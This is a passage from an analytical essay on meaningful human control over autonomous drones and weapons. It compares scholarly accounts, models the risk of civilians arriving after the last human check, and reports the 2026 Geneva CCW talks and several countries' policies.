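Setting limits for the mission doesn't meet this standard, because someone would set them for any autonomous weapon. One attack may cover several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. By this reasoning, a strike on a column of ten tanks could count as one attack, but hunting ten tanks across a district for two hours would have to count as several.

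Article 36 recognised that some ship guns and anti-armour munitions already fire automatically. Armies justify these weapons by pointing out that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works. Article 36 complained that British doctrine didn't specify how tight these limits should be, but didn't propose any figures itself.

The group's director, Richard Moyes, later expanded the idea with Heather Roff in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They start from the premise that someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, isn't in control. They add that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that the user should act while the information is still relevant. They also call for a way to intervene in time, but allow "another system, process,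 or human" to do it. On a generous reading, a timer that cancels an old approval on a jammed drone would count as intervention, even though nobody can reach the drone.

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law, criticised Article 36's three requirements in an article for the Modern War Institute. She argues that the law of war already requires the information, that waiting for a person to act gives up the speed advantage of autonomy, and that accountability comes after the attack and so doesn't affect how the weapon behaves. She is right about the information, but software that proposes targets without giving reasons makes that duty harder to fulfil, which is a good reason to restate it. Her argument about speed assumes that the advantage is worth having, which the campaigners dispute.

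### Reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on the work of John Fischer and Mark Ravizza in the philosophy of free will. Fischer and Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug or a phobia fails this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the test to the whole arrangement of weapon, operators, designers and commanders, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

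The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. This includes how the system would have acted if the circumstances had been different. If a planner would call off an attack because children were present, the system must also be one that would hold back. A drone that hits a lorry on an empty road fails this condition if it would also have hit the lorry with a school bus alongside. Their example of such a failure is image software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

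The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person needn't be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely but is still to blame for choosing to drink.

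Neither condition requires a live link. Designers can meet the tracking condition partly by changing the surroundings, as when a city gives self-driving cars a separate lane to keep them away from cyclists. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that a weapon that started attacks unsupervised on a disorderly battlefield would not be under meaningful control, because robots at the time couldn't respond to enough of what mattered.

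Meaningful control in this sense doesn't guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it and is still guilty. If the reports from Chasiv Yar are right, the Ukrainians who told ten drones to destroy everything in an area may have met both conditions, whether or not the attack was lawful, because the drones did what their senders wanted and the senders knew what that was.

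### A graded model

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, doubt that one level of control can suit every weapon. They start instead from three jobs that people must always do. A person must act as a fail-safe who stops a malfunction from killing civilians, must be someone a court could hold criminally responsible, and must make the moral decision to take a life, so that no machine makes it. They then set out five levels of control:

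| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, such as a planned attack on a known target |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By agreed exception, for defence against objects only |
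| 5 | Software selects and attacks within limits that people set beforehand | Not allowed, unless the limits are so tight that the choice is really a person's |

Governments would have to agree on the exceptions, which would each depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Approval at level 3 might be enough for attacks on soldiers in a desert or at sea, where no civilians are present. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, which favours levels 1 and 2.

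Amoroso and Tamburrini think the crew chooses the targets when it fires several British Brimstone missiles at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. If the crew instead marks a box on the map and the missile searches for a target inside it, they think the missile makes the choice. The Royal Air Force couldn't use that autonomous mode under its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and had the missile modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

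In this model, a drone that searches for targets under a supervisor's veto is at level 4 while the link works and moves to level 5 when the link fails. A drone already locked onto a lorry that its pilot chose stays at level 1 even if the link fails, because a person has selected the target and started the attack.

### An approval given in seconds

Kwik reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) and found five common elements: awareness, choice of weapon, control of the context, prediction and accountability. For a drone attack, the main questions in this and the other accounts are what the person knows, how much time they have, what they can still change and who is accountable for the result.

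Trabucco describes an imaginary case in which all four go wrong. A Reaper drone spots an enemy vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and asks its operator for permission to strike. With one second left, while the operator is still deliberating, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. The screen asked for approval, but the software was set to fire if the operator didn't answer, so the operator had only a veto. Whoever chose that setting bears more responsibility than the operator, who had 15 seconds to find out what it did.

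Even when the weapon waits for approval, an approval given in seconds can be meaningless. UNA-UK, the British branch of a movement that supports the United Nations, reports that a panel agreed that giving an operator only seconds to approve a target falls short of meaningful control. That is right for someone seeing the target for the first time. The soldier with the unexplained "enemy command post" performs Article 36's positive action but can't act as a fail-safe, because he or she lacks the information needed to check the target.

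But a pilot who has followed a lorry for ten minutes may need only two seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for planned attacks follows the same reasoning, because people have already studied the target and only have to check for changes. A minimum decision time doesn't reflect this difference between the pilot and the soldier. A record of how long anyone had examined the target before the final click would be more useful.

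Enemark told a British parliamentary inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that adding software can also weaken control well before a weapon becomes fully autonomous. An operator who chooses only from a software-generated shortlist is at level 2, which Amoroso and Tamburrini allow by default, but may have less control than that level suggests.

### A veto without a link

When the link fails, the supervisor can no longer intervene, however much they know, and any remaining control has to come from decisions people have already made. Remote control of Russia's Uran-9 combat robot often failed in Syria, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

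Article 36's three requirements don't include a veto, so losing the veto doesn't automatically violate them. If the pilot saw the lorry, understood what was around it and started the attack, the drone may finish the attack after the link fails, though the pilot's information is getting older. If the drone was still searching when the link failed, no operator starts the attack on the particular vehicle it finds, so the requirements aren't met.

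For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, human control of a drone cut off from its operator depends on how the drone would respond if circumstances changed. The drone might detect people near the target and turn away, or its planners might have chosen a place where people were unlikely to appear. Either safeguard could keep the outcome in line with human reasons without a radio link, provided somebody understood how far to rely on it.

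### Control before launch

Some writers think the search for human control shouldn't start with the last seconds before an attack. In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco argues that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life. Engineers choose the training pictures and design the screen. Commanders decide on testing, rules of engagement and whether to use the weapon in a particular place. Operators guide, watch and stop it, but may have the least control because they are tired, overloaded or too slow. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes a similar case for replacing the loop labels, which set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement.

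DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The operator mainly presses a button authorising the gun to track and fire, and a former operator said this was close to the limit of what people can react to. If people meaningfully control C-RAM, they do so mostly by deciding where to put it and what it may shoot at.

Wood (2026) takes this reasoning furthest. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he defends the claim that a weapon can be under meaningful control even if nobody can watch or stop it after launch. The argument runs as follows:

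1. Machines carry out processes and don't decide anything, so the decision to use force always belongs to people.
2. A person can make that decision by setting the rules a weapon follows, without being present when it fires.
3. If the person understands the weapon and narrows what it can do closely enough, its attacks extend that person's will.
4. A weapon that extends a person's will in this way is under meaningful control, so the lack of live oversight alone doesn't make its use wrong.

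Much of the argument depends on how far people can limit the possible outcomes. Some limits are physical. A drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. Other limits restrict the area, the hours, the kinds of target and the number of attacks. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. Its users could keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it over fields only at night. They would need to be careful with the night rule at harvest time, when farmers may work after dark.

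Wood also suggests requiring several sensors to agree before an attack. Suppose sensors for radar, engine noise and ground vibration each mistake 10 per cent of cars for tanks. If their errors are independent, all three make this mistake for only 0.1 per cent of cars. They could still all mistake a bulldozer for a tank, because it is also large, loud and heavy. Requiring agreement also means missing more tanks. If each sensor recognises 90 per cent of tanks, again with independent errors, all three together recognise only 73 per cent.

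Article 36 openly asked for a treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons in its 2013 paper, so its standard was hardly the "ban in disguise" that Wood calls it. Wood's better point is that a rule requiring a person in every attack would also forbid missile defences that almost nobody objects to.

Wood's own idea of control, though, rules out very little. He argues that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it and is using it in a negligent, criminal way. On this view, protecting civilians depends on other requirements, some of which Wood supplies. Users must be competent, act in good faith and be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do, and the weapon must not keep learning in the field. He adds that other legal and moral principles may still forbid a particular weapon or mission.

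Wood worries more about software that recommends targets to people. A tired analyst who defers to such software has handed the decision to it, even if the analyst approves every strike. Wood thinks this can be a greater hazard than an unsupervised weapon whose user had to think through the attack beforehand. The comparison is fair only if commanders do think it through. Like the analyst, they may rely on software they don't question, in their case for the map, the list of targets and the estimate of civilian traffic.

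### When the scene changes

Control before launch depends on the scene staying much as the planner expected. Suppose civilians reach a target area at random times, at an average rate of r arrivals an hour. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours of the last human look is:

chance of an arrival = 1 − e^(−r × t)

At one arrival an hour, the chance is about 3 per cent in two minutes and 15 per cent in ten. It depends just as much on the place as on the delay:

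| Time since the last look | One arrival a day | One arrival an hour | One arrival a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.02% | 0.6% | 28% |
| 2 minutes | 0.1% | 3% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 15% | Over 99% |
| 2 hours | 8% | 86% | Over 99% |

A working link would make a large difference. In the earlier example, a supervisor needed 12 seconds to notice a change, react and turn the drone away. If perfectly attentive, the supervisor would miss only people who arrived in the last 12 seconds. At one arrival an hour, the chance of someone arriving in that time is 0.3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a drone that nobody has been able to reach for ten minutes.

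Planning can achieve nearly as much. If the commander picks a place with one arrival a day, the risk over ten minutes is 0.7 per cent, even with no link. This supports Wood's claim that limits set before launch can partly replace supervision. But the commander has to know the arrival rate, and war changes it. If people start fleeing along a quiet track at one a minute, the risk rises to near certainty, and nobody can update the drone without a link.

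No single time limit suits every place. To keep the chance that a civilian arrives below 5 per cent, an approval could last over an hour where one person comes a day, about three minutes where one comes an hour, and only three seconds where one comes a minute. The risk also grows with the number of attacks. If a unit makes 20 attacks, each two minutes after the last look and each in a place with one arrival an hour, there is a 49 per cent chance that a civilian has arrived in at least one of those places.

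A civilian who arrives won't necessarily be killed, because they may leave again or stay outside the blast. People also travel together. If the same number of civilians came in groups of ten, arrivals would be a tenth as frequent, but each could put ten people in danger.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the same objection to the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough. They argue that the state still owes civilians care after launch, but its agents can no longer provide it. They cite the newer version of Israel's Harpy, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time, the enemy could move a radar from empty ground to the edge of a school. Even if civilians arrive at random and average only one a day, the chance that at least one arrives within nine hours is 31 per cent.

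Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, yet nobody concludes that the soldier had no control of the rifle. He accepts that greater gaps in time and distance require greater precautions. On these figures, a 20-second delay on a quiet road adds little risk, so losing the link just before impact needn't end meaningful control. A search lasting hours is different in practice because the precautions would have to keep civilians out of the area throughout.

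The drone could also look for people by itself. If its software recognised 80 per cent of new arrivals and broke off the attack each time, the 15 per cent risk would fall to 3 per cent. That would bring the drone closer to meeting the tracking condition, but civilians' safety would then depend on how well the software recognises them.

### Software that nobody can fully explain

A neural network consists of millions of learned numbers, and its makers often can't explain why it labelled a particular shape a tank. This makes it harder to have the knowledge that every account of meaningful human control requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that such software makes mistakes no person would make. In tests with pictures designed to mislead it, image software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. After such an error, a commander could plausibly claim that nobody could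 have foreseen it.

The usual reply is that users need to understand what a weapon does, not how it works inside. Trabucco notes that nobody expects commanders to know the physics of bullets, only the risks of firing them. Wood compares opaque software to a fragmentation grenade. A soldier can't predict where each fragment will go, but knows roughly how far they fly and chooses where to throw the grenade.

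The comparison holds only under conditions like those of the tests. Engineers can set off a hundred grenades and measure the spread, which will be much the same next week, but a network's error rate can change with the weather or the traffic.

The reply is therefore strongest for a narrow task that testers have tried many times in similar surroundings, such as recognising large ships on the open sea, and weakest for picking out fighters in a town. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field, but frequent retraining between missions raises a similar problem.

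Wood also argues that unpredictability may breach the law, which forbids weapons whose effects the user can't limit, but that it isn't a lack of control. This keeps his definition intact but doesn't make the drone any safer to use. A commander who can't predict what the software will attack still has a strong reason not to launch the drone.

### Who answers for the attack

Spreading control over engineers, commanders and operators makes it easy for each to rely on the others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can leave nobody responsible. The programmers know the software's limits but think its use is the commander's business. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software for lack of training. Even though everyone meant well, the tracing condition fails because no single person both understands the software and accepts responsibility for its use.

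The people closest to an accident often get the blame. DiNapoli cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. American transport safety investigators found that the design of the ship's new touchscreen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to one news investigation, nobody who developed or introduced the system faced any known consequences.

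A drone operator who approves what the software recommends could end up in the same position. Trabucco treats responsibility as separate from control and settled afterwards. Roff and Moyes reply in effect that people who expect to answer for an attack prepare for it differently, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise want someone to have the ability and the motive to prevent harm in advance. An army could meet this demand by naming one officer before each mission who has seen the test results, knows where the software fails and signs for the area and the time limit. The officer responsible would then also understand the software, though a programmer who hid a fault would still be to blame.

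Amoroso and Tamburrini's third job, the moral decision to take a life, is harder to do in advance. They argue that killing someone without a person deciding to do so is disrespectful, even if the target is lawful. Wood would answer that the person who launched the weapon made that decision. Soldiers who shell a trench don't consider each enemy inside it either, so the objection seems to apply to much more than drones unless its supporters can explain why artillery is different. One possible difference is that gunners know which trench they are shelling, while the sender of a searching drone may not know whether it will find anyone.

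### Which missions pass

The accounts differ less over drones in current use than the argument about autonomy suggests. None of these writers assessed the missions below, so the verdicts apply their criteria and are open to dispute:

| Mission | Article 36 | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies a fibre-optic drone into a lorry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
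| Pilot marks a lorry and the link fails 20 seconds before impact | Yes | Yes, if the pilot knows when the lock can slip | Yes | Yes |
| Drone flies for hours to a refinery that planners chose | Probably, if the information is still good | Yes, if planners allowed for the people who work there | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer approves an unexplained target in 20 seconds | No | Probably not | No | No, if the reviewer just defers |
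| Interceptor picks out drones by itself under a veto | Doubtful | Yes, if crewed aircraft stay away | Yes, if the veto is real | Yes |
| Drone without a link searches a road for military vehicles | No | Not with ordinary traffic on the road | No | Only if users can foresee and limit its mistakes |

The interceptor exposes a weakness in the graded model. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a human veto as enough control for defence against objects, but in the earlier example of a head-on interception, the supervisor had 4.5 seconds too little to use it. That effectively puts the weapon at level 5, which they exclude. Their exception for very tight limits might still permit it. If the crew opens a small block of sky to the interceptor for two minutes, after checking that only enemy drones are coming through, the crew has largely chosen the target.

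The accounts disagree most about the searching drone. A commander might send one over open sea with orders to attack only large warships for the next ten minutes. Wood could accept that, and so could Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven if tests had shown that the software ignores ferries and fishing boats. Article 36 would still object that nobody had considered the particular ship. Even Wood's conditions would be very hard to meet on a supply road where a civilian vehicle passes every minute on average. Two minutes after a person last looked, there is an 86 per cent chance that another civilian vehicle has entered the area.

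## National policies and the Geneva talks

Unlike theories of meaningful control, the law of armed conflict binds every army that launches a drone. Governments agree that this law covers autonomous weapons, but they have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about whether such weapons also need separate rules. In September 2026 they settled on a working definition, and in November they gave themselves two more years to develop an agreement, without deciding whether it will be binding.

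### Legal duties after the link fails

Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine, sets out these duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The duties fall on states and people, not on machines. If a drone attacks after losing contact, the legality of the attack therefore depends on what its commander and crew knew and decided beforehand.

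The requirement of distinction is easiest to meet when a person has marked the target. A pilot who identified a military lorry on clear video made the distinction before the link failed. If the lock then slips to a civilian lorry, that is an accident, unless the crew knew it was likely to happen. When a drone searches a road by itself, nobody has looked at the vehicle it attacks, so the commander has to rely on the software and the choice of road. In the earlier example of a district with mostly civilian traffic, about half of the vehicles the software flagged were civilian, and a commander who knew that could hardly claim to be directing the attack at military vehicles.

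Proportionality is harder to settle in advance because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. Destroying a fuel lorry may justify some risk to a passer-by but not to a full bus, and the military advantage is greater just before an offensive than in a quiet week. Recognition software can count the people in a picture, but it can't judge how much harm destroying the lorry would justify. Planners can avoid this problem by choosing places where the judgement will hardly change, such as the open sea. They can also make the drone break off whenever it detects a person near the target, but this rules out some lawful attacks and protects only the people the software detects.

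Losing contact with a drone causes the most difficulty for the duty of precaution. Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. Without a link, nothing new can become apparent to the crew, who could argue that they have breached no duty because the law demands only feasible precautions. But the same article tells planners to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, so they have to plan for losing contact before launch. If a fibre-optic drone could reach the same lorry at a similar cost, its pilot could still turn it away, and the commander would need a good reason to send a drone that nobody could stop. For targets beyond the reach of any cable, planners have to take precautions when they choose the timing, route and aim point.

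### What the Geneva definition covers

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records that a group of government experts had met for 30 days over three years to draft "elements" of a possible agreement. The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September.

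GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Shortly before the group adopted the final version, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system is capable of doing, according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

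The definition makes an exception for attacks on a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. In den Bosch explained that the people planning, ordering or carrying out the attack must have chosen the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of target and the machine decides which objects in that class to attack, the exception doesn't apply. The Pentagon's directive draws almost the same line between a group and a class. But its semi-autonomous category depends on what a weapon is intended to do, whereas the Geneva definition is based on the weapon's capabilities.

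In den Bosch did not discuss particular drones, but his explanation suggests these results:

| Drone | Within the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can attack only the lorry its pilot marked | No | A person chose the target |
| Can attack only a tank column that a reconnaissance crew identified | No | People chose the group |
| Searches a road for any military vehicle, with no link | Yes | The software chooses within a class |
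| Can search by itself, but its crew always marks the target | Probably | It has the capability, even if nobody uses it |

The capability test could therefore cover many drones that crews use cautiously. If Ukraine's Hornet can engage targets by itself, as Janes says, it probably meets the definition even in a unit whose operators approve every target. A software update could also bring a drone within the definition without visibly changing the aircraft. The other elements apply to any weapon that meets the definition, but meeting it doesn't make a weapon unlawful.

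Delegates were still arguing over the exception in the final week. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called it a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the more ground it covers. Brazil, supported by Ireland, Panama and Nigeria, proposed tying the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh wanted to replace "a specific group of targets" with "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each member of the group. On the last day, In den Bosch still used the original word order, and his explanation included no time limit. If a tank column scatters before the drones arrive, an army might still argue that the drones are attacking a group that people chose.

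States also disagreed about the word "lethal". South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force explicitly. Panama objected to limiting it to weapons that kill, since the law also protects civilians from injury and property damage. The explanation from In den Bosch covers any use of a system with the defined capability. An interceptor that finds its own targets would therefore probably count, even though the drones it attacks have no crew.

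### Judgement, control and deactivation

The experts agreed that control and human judgement are necessary for attacks to comply with the law, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Italy's delegate told the preparatory meeting that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Indirect control would presumably include limits that a commander sets before launch, so the principle alone doesn't require a working link to the drone.

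The draft had been more specific. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the experts on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty listed the measures it then contained:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the use of force is lawful
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
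- assurance that only a person can change the target and the mission's parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Whoever launches a target-seeking drone that has no communications link could arrange the chain of command and the limits beforehand, but deactivation is harder. A timer or a self-destruct device will eventually end the search, but it can't respond to a bus that pulls up beside the target. The drone therefore meets a deactivation requirement if an automatic shutdown is enough, but not if a person must be able to stop the weapon during the attack.

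These measures do not cover terminal guidance as long as the drone can attack only what its pilot marked, because such a drone is outside the definition. The general law still applies to it, but the draft would not require its maker to let the pilot call off the attack.

The final report does not include the rule on changing the mission's parameters. On the last afternoon, Türkiye was still putting on record its interpretation that the rule would allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, Norway and France both listed the rule's subject among the topics missing from the report, so the experts seem to have dropped it in the last few hours.

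It is less clear whether the report kept the limits on time and area and the ability to deactivate the weapon. No state at that meeting named them among the cuts, and Norway said the report still contains basic measures for keeping control. But the campaign group Maat for Peace called for both in the same statement that criticised the report's omissions, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the report restates general principles without turning them into specific directions for the people who develop and use these weapons.

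The elements aren't binding. Türkiye stated that they create no new legal obligations and that "control" shouldn't mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. If other states take the same view, the elements could be read to allow a drone that nobody can communicate with after launch.

### What the experts cut

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final report no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Ireland regretted that it also left out legal reviews of weapons after modification. Brazil said the experts had diluted the prohibitions and omitted the existing ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate or limit.

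These cuts matter for drones. A review after each modification would have covered retrained recognition software. A predictability requirement would have given manufacturers a reason to test how a searching drone behaves in snow or mixed traffic. A traceability requirement would have called for a record of why the drone attacked, which a one-way drone without a link seldom leaves.

Public statements don't show which state was responsible for each cut. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but didn't name them. The experts also discussed the paragraphs on human control in an informal session, so the formal record doesn't show who made which concessions.

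According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, In den Bosch said he removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria said the paragraph dealt partly with manufacturing. The United States later said that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modified weapons. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to blame the treaty's opponents, but its account is plausible because both countries openly oppose new binding rules.

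### The Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The instrument could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

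This goes further than the previous Review Conference in 2021, when the parties agreed only to ten days of talks the following year to consider "possible measures", according to Human Rights Watch. But this still falls well short of what supporters of a treaty wanted. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

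Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. It is, but any party can block it when the two years end, so the consensus rule is a bigger obstacle than the choice between "develop" and "negotiate".

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. In its view, the law of armed conflict already fully covers these weapons, and they could even reduce the harm the law is meant to prevent. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

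The United States also argues that existing law suffices, according to a Reuters report from March carried by ThePrint. But it wants more detailed work on how that law applies. At the preparatory meeting it asked for a multi-year mandate, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states meet their obligations. It argued that the experts need to keep up with rapid changes in technology and practice.

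The ICRC thinks general rules are not enough, because users struggle to predict and limit what an autonomous weapon will do. It wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ICRC (2026) would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a van becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use, for example if it is carrying ammunition, and a camera usually can't establish this. Under this rule, a drone without a link could select tanks as targets, but not vans or a propane tank at a petrol station.

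Campaigners want much the same bans and stress the urgency. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. It calls for a one-year negotiating mandate before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. According to Anews, the UN human rights office also said that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people.

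Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states that called in September 2025 for negotiations based on the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. These states mainly argue that ten years of discussion have identified the problems and that more discussion won't solve them. Austria also fears that, without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Norway would allow a binding treaty alongside practical guidelines, which might make it easier for sceptics to join.

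The hardest objection for these states to answer came from Singapore, which shares the hope for binding rules but said a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most able to build and use the weapons stayed out. In 2021 Human Rights Watch suggested negotiating outside the CCW, as other states had done for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the consensus rule but would not answer Singapore's objection. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 five of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. Members of a treaty on autonomous drones would face the same pressure to leave if they were at war with a country that had not signed. The treaty could still restrain the many armies and manufacturers in countries that joined.

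South Africa and South Korea want to keep the talks within the CCW because the main military powers take part there. South Africa also wants a clear negotiating mandate, which could move the talks beyond years of general discussion.

### Five stated policies

China's position is unclear. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among 40 countries that wanted new law, but noted that it supported a ban on use only, which would let it go on developing and producing the weapons. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an older forum essay, describes a Chinese definition so strict that few weapons would meet it. Among other things, the weapon would have to kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that hunts only tanks wouldn't qualify, even if it had no link to an operator. Chinese delegates interviewed for the essay didn't consider the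 definition narrow, because they expected weapons with no human oversight to exist soon.

In September 2026 China accepted the much wider Geneva definition, but only as a working description. It asked for a new mandate acceptable to all sides, without saying whether the result should be binding. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that China remains rhetorically committed to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation.

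The policy that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand. A person therefore doesn't have to choose each target, and a drone that loses its link could comply if its limits were tight enough. Britain announced no change to this policy in its statements to the experts on 3 September and to the preparatory meeting a few days later. Both times it praised the compromise but didn't say whether it wanted the next agreement to be binding.

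NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 but leaves decisions about particular weapons to its members. One principle, like its American counterpart, calls for the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves, but doesn't require a person to be able to do so during every attack. The members disagree about a treaty. Norway wants negotiations on binding rules, while the United States opposes such rules and Türkiye says the experts' work shouldn't be a step towards them. France told the preparatory meeting that it could support negotiations but would work towards any mandate that won consensus. The European Union, to which many NATO members belong, favours banning weapons that can't comply with the law and regulating the others, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*.

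Russia would let each state decide what form human control takes. It could therefore claim that the crews who sent Molniya drones without antennas to Zaporizhzhia exercised control by choosing a petrol station as the target. Outsiders would find that claim hard to test, because Russia hasn't specified what would count as too little control.

Ukraine officially denies fielding weapons that select and engage targets without people, which seems to contradict Mykhailo Fedorov's account of autonomous attacks in 2024. Both could be true if those attacks were trials and the army never adopted the weapon for regular use. The legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to a battlefield trial as they do to any other attack.
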